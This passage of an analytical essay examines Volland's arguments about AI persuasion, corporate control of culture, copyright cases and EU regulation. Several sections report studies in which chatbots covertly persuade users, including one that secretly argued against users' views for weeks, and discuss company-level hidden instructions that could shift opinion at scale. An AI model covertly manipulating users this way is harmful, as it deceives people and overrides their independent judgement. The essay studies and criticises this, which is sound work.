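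Two studies come closer to that test. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Warning participants that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by about 9 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a more thorough warning, which disclosed the chatbot's intention and showed its instructions word for word. This warning reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simple label made little difference.

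Neither study gives evidence that people are easier to persuade when they notice the attempt. A hidden persuader keeps whatever advantage secrecy brings, but it can argue its case far less fully. Volland is right that people should understand what a program is trying to do, but if he thinks the program's power comes mostly from concealment, he is mistaken.

The same shortage of attention limits open persuasion outside the laboratory. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements, but their participants had agreed to take part in a survey, whereas a voter can close the window. Simon therefore considers getting people's attention harder than persuading them. Even so, he cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including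 the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US campaigns are trying out AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Volland foresaw this political use of language. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that the strong persuasive effects found in studies carry over to the real world. A successful hidden campaign would be hard to spot, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

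A chatbot can also tilt what people read without anyone running a campaign. Just before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users asked their own accounts the same political questions with memory on and off, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). With memory on, the answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, because of what they emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote.

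Few users would notice such a tilt, so it matches Volland's description of influence in the background. But these preliminary results are about the answers, not the users' opinions. Answers that lean towards people's existing views also seem more likely to entrench those views than to change them.

Velez and colleagues' result also has limits, since it covers only one economic policy over eight weeks, and people may hold firmer views on such a policy than on a new product or an unfamiliar politician. Even a shift of one percentage point can matter. In *OVERLOAD*, Volland notes that OpenAI already counted 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT at the end of 2023. If a hidden instruction shifted opinion among that many people by one percentage point, a million of them would change sides.

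## Who controls culture, and what Volland would do about it

Only the company that runs a chatbot can give the same hidden instruction to all its users, so the number and reach of these companies matter. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT* cites an OpenAI report on usage up to July 2025 that puts ChatGPT's users at ten per cent of the world's population.

Volland expected power to be concentrated in a few companies because of the resources AI needs. In his essay for Francke and colleagues, he attributes AI's recent growth to huge computing capacity and large amounts of data. Developers could build powerful programs only once they had almost endless examples from online databases, social media and digitised archives, libraries and museums. He thinks the big technology companies have a special role in culture because nobody else has such large data centres or such access to data. His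 example is Google, which digitised large libraries for Google Books, built the search engine Google Scholar and founded the Google Cultural Institute, which puts museum collections online.

In his 2018 book, Volland writes that IBM, Microsoft and Baidu employ thousands of people to develop neural networks, often without knowing which products will benefit. He calls this a gigantic bet that the most profitable companies will soon be those with the cleverest algorithms, and no longer those with the best staff. He admits that some of the resulting products are much better than anything before them, but he worries about who will end up owning them.

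### Scans and data centres

Volland was right about computing power but less so about data. The strongest public models come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only Google owns Google Books. Anthropic, founded in 2021, assembled its own library within a few years. According to a June 2025 ruling by the US judge William Alsup, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought millions of printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Google's long head start in scanning therefore gave it less of an advantage than Volland's example suggests.

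Data centres are harder to get, because building one costs a newcomer much more than copying a library. As they grew, OpenAI used Microsoft's computers and Anthropic used Amazon's and Google's. All three suppliers also invested in their customers.

Open-weight models reduce this control somewhat. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. A publisher could translate manuscripts on its own machines without sending them to OpenAI, and no company could later change the model without the publisher's knowledge. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. The company that trained a model has also already chosen the training examples, so users gain much less control over how the model was made than over how they run it.

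### Payment or control?

Copyright gives authors and musicians a claim on the companies that use their work. German law allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner objects. For works online, the objection must be machine-readable. Volland's *OVERLOAD* carries such an objection on its copyright page. He heads a publishing house, so he has both a commercial and a cultural interest in this question.

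On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled on how far the permission extends. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests. The court decided that the model contained the lyrics and that this counted as copying. In its view, the law permits copies made to prepare an analysis, but not a model that retains whole works. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics that ChatGPT produced. The ruling was open to appeal.

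A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of what a model contains. Getty Images had sued Stability AI for allegedly exploiting its photographs in an image generator. The judge found that the model's weights did not store the photographs and so were not an "infringing copy". The cases concerned different laws and evidence, since GEMA could show lyrics coming out almost word for word. Still, developers and artists have no common European answer on what a model contains.

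In the American case, Alsup decided that Anthropic could train on books without permission because this was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The settlement compensated authors and publishers for past copying but gave them no say over future models.

In 2024, GEMA also proposed a licence under which AI companies would pay 30 per cent of their net income from generated music. Such deals would help musicians but might increase the concentration that worries Volland, because a large company can afford a $1.5 billion bill and a small European competitor can't. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by tying fees to income, as GEMA's proposal does.

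Copyright also misses some harms. A fake book under a real author's name can damage that author's reputation without copying a sentence. In his interview with Frankfurter Buchmesse, Volland says the two issues publishers were debating most hotly in February 2024 were the use of books as training data and fake books under the names of real authors such as Jane Friedman, an American writer on publishing.

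### What Volland proposes

Volland does not want to stop the technology. In the 2018 book, he argues that it cannot be stopped because companies earn too much from it, politicians find the data too tempting and users enjoy the convenience too much. He adds that stopping a technology has never worked. That historical claim is too strong, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry largely stopped making them. But those gases had substitutes, and few consumers cared which gas their refrigerator used. His argument about money and convenience is therefore stronger than his argument about history.

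Volland hopes that people will decide for themselves when not to use creative AI. He also asks what transparency, control and participation there must be for citizens, politics and society. That question concerns institutions, but most of his practical advice is for individuals.

The 2021 question-and-answer book applies that advice to everyday life. According to Eyes & Ears of Europe, it is for people who use Facebook, find their way with Google Maps and order pizza through Alexa. It discusses whether they live in a filter bubble (a stream of content that mostly confirms their views) and how they could get out, whether digital companies manipulate them, and whether their devices spy on them. Volland calls on readers to take over digital life and shape it for their own benefit. For companies, he and Colin Hauer wrote an article on six steps to using AI properly, published in *KI & Publishing*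 (2021), a special issue of the trade magazine dpr.

*OVERLOAD* teaches its most concrete lesson by example. To check the 90 per cent figure, Volland traced the citations back one by one instead of relying on the reputation of whoever had printed it. A briefing for the European Parliament led back to Europol, while another report gave no source and said only "Experts believe". Readers can copy this method without technical knowledge, though few have the time to use it on every news item.

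His recent advice is more about work. On the podcast by marbet, he expects jobs that need empathy and spontaneity, or that involve unclear data, to be safer than repetitive jobs with plenty of data. According to the abstract of his June 2026 talk at Freelance Unlocked, AI is automating even expertise, and faster than expected. He thinks technology can't replicate the unexpected collision of different perspectives, so he advises freelancers to build networks. The experiments on variety support this to some extent, because the models tested could not match the range of ideas in a group of people. But a network whose members send every idea through the same chatbot would lose some of that advantage.

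In the 2024 interview with Frankfurter Buchmesse, Volland argues that technology companies pay little attention to many risks at first, so authors, users and society need a counterweight. He also wants politicians to think more positively, promote European AI and spread knowledge about AI through education. He says even small publishers can use the new tools because it is easy to get started with them.

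In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model that fits this programme quite well. They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, which excluded websites whose owners had objected to AI training. Apertus was less capable than the leading commercial models. A public model can offer the transparency Volland asks for, but it will limit the companies' power only if people use it.

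### Inspecting a system

Volland also belongs to Z-Inspection, a network that assesses whether AI projects are trustworthy. By early 2024, 26 affiliated university laboratories from Finland to Nigeria were working with its method, he told Frankfurter Buchmesse. Its founder, Roberto Zicari, and colleagues describe three phases in *Z-Inspection* (2021):

1. **Set-up.** The team checks its members for conflicts of interest, brings in experts from fields such as law, medicine, ethics and computer science, and agrees on what it will examine.
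2. **Assessment.** The experts work through situations in which people use the system and ask for evidence behind the developers' claims. They compare the problems they find with the European Commission's expert guidelines for trustworthy AI, which include human oversight, privacy and fairness.
3. **Resolution.** The team discusses conflicts between these aims with the people responsible for the system and recommends what to change.

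Volland is one of about forty co-authors of *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), a case study of a system that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a possible cardiac arrest. In an earlier test on 108,607 recorded calls, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues found that the system recognised 84 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 73 per cent for the dispatchers, and was about ten seconds faster. But only 918 of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so even a low rate of false alarms meant that about four in five alerts were wrong.

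The Z-Inspection team pointed out that dispatchers could not see why the system had raised an alert, so it was hard to know when to trust it. The team also worried that the system might work less well for callers whose first language was not Danish. Developers who look only at average accuracy could easily miss both problems.

Volland told marbet that medicine is the one field where he is certain machines will help people do better. The Copenhagen system beat people on recordings but helped dispatchers little at work, where the result also depended on how they responded to its alerts. In a randomised trial that Blomberg and colleagues published in 2021, dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93.1 per cent of cardiac arrests and those who did not see them recognised 90.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

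Z-Inspection depends on cooperation, so a technology company that does not want inspectors can decline. Two people who co-wrote the Copenhagen case worked for the emergency service, which gave the team inside knowledge but made it less independent.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is compulsory, and since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The harm requirement leaves a large gap. The chatbot that secretly argued against users' views for eight weeks was certainly deceptive, but a regulator would struggle to show that a shift of one percentage point had seriously harmed anybody.

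The Act has also banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for signs of anger, but not its employees'. The Act's definition covers only biometric data such as faces and voices, so software that works out a customer's mood from typed messages falls outside the ban, although language is the channel that concerns Volland most.

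Rules on labelling followed in August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in a professional capacity must disclose it. Providers must also mark generated images, sound and text in a way that software can detect. The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule.

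In her 2019 essay for Francke and colleagues, Manuela Lenzen suggested that society should discuss compulsory labelling. She wanted people to know at all times whether they were communicating with a machine, and who it was connected to and shared their data with. The AI Act covers the first part of her proposal, and data-protection law covers some of the second. Lenzen also asked designers to build "originals" instead of copies of humans and animals, which labelling cannot achieve.

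Under the Act, publishers must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Publishers can therefore use AI without telling readers for much of the work where Volland considers it most important, such as translation and text editing. That is reasonable if editors check the text carefully, but readers can't tell whether they did.

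The rule most relevant to cultural works took effect in August 2025 and requires developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for respecting copyright. This gives Volland some of the transparency he asked for in 2018. But the summary does not have to list individual books or songs, so a novelist may still not find out whether a company used her work.

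### Do labels and lessons help?

Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups.

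This result is less odd than it sounds, because learning who wrote an argument about taxes doesn't make the argument better or worse. A label ought to matter more for a fake video, which is worthless as evidence. Yet when Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime, it influenced their judgements of guilt even when they had been warned that it was fake. Some viewers relied on the video even though they believed the warning.

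Labels can also make true reports seem less accurate. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The drop was under 3 points. This is awkward for Volland, who fears that fakes will damage trust in everything else, because a label meant to protect trust could slightly reduce it.

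Education takes longer. GMK (2026), a German association for media education, describes a workshop on deepfakes that opens with the game "AI or not?". Participants decide which pictures and videos are authentic, sometimes by majority vote. Children and adults both enjoy the game, but it mainly teaches people to judge by eye, and Volland himself would have walked past the artificial Rembrandt in a museum. Looking for a picture's source, as he looked for the source of the 90 per cent figure, will probably remain useful for longer than checking for odd fingers.

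The best evidence for education comes from a much longer course. In *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues report a randomised trial with 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. Pupils who were offered four months of lessons on health misinformation became better at telling true claims from false ones, and so did their parents. Four months after the course, the pupils were still better at this, and they also did better on political claims the lessons had not covered. The trial did not concern deepfakes or chatbots, but it supports Volland's belief that people can learn to judge information for themselves, if schools give them enough time.

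### A say for more than individuals

Informed people still can't offset the power of a large company by themselves. The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that people cannot protect their privacy one consent form at a time, because too many organisations collect their data and much of the harm appears only when somebody combines it later. The same is true of chatbots. A user who understands neural networks perfectly may still not see a company's hidden instruction, and a songwriter who objects to ChatGPT's use of her lyrics has little chance of negotiating with OpenAI on her own.

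Volland partly anticipates this objection. In his 2018 introduction, he asks that politics and society have a say, as well as individuals, and his later call for a counterweight follows from the same idea. His German word for "a say" is *Mitbestimmung*, which is also the term for employees' legal right to a voice in how their company is run. German works councils, for example, can block technology that monitors employees until the employer reaches an agreement with them. Volland does not specify in the introduction who would have such a right over creative AI.

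Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for almost five months in 2023, and their union won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them if material they receive came from it. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The contract gives them something close to the freedom Volland wants, to decide when not to use a machine, and it also protects writers who know nothing about how the programs work. Readers and listeners have no comparable union, so they depend more on legislators and regulators.
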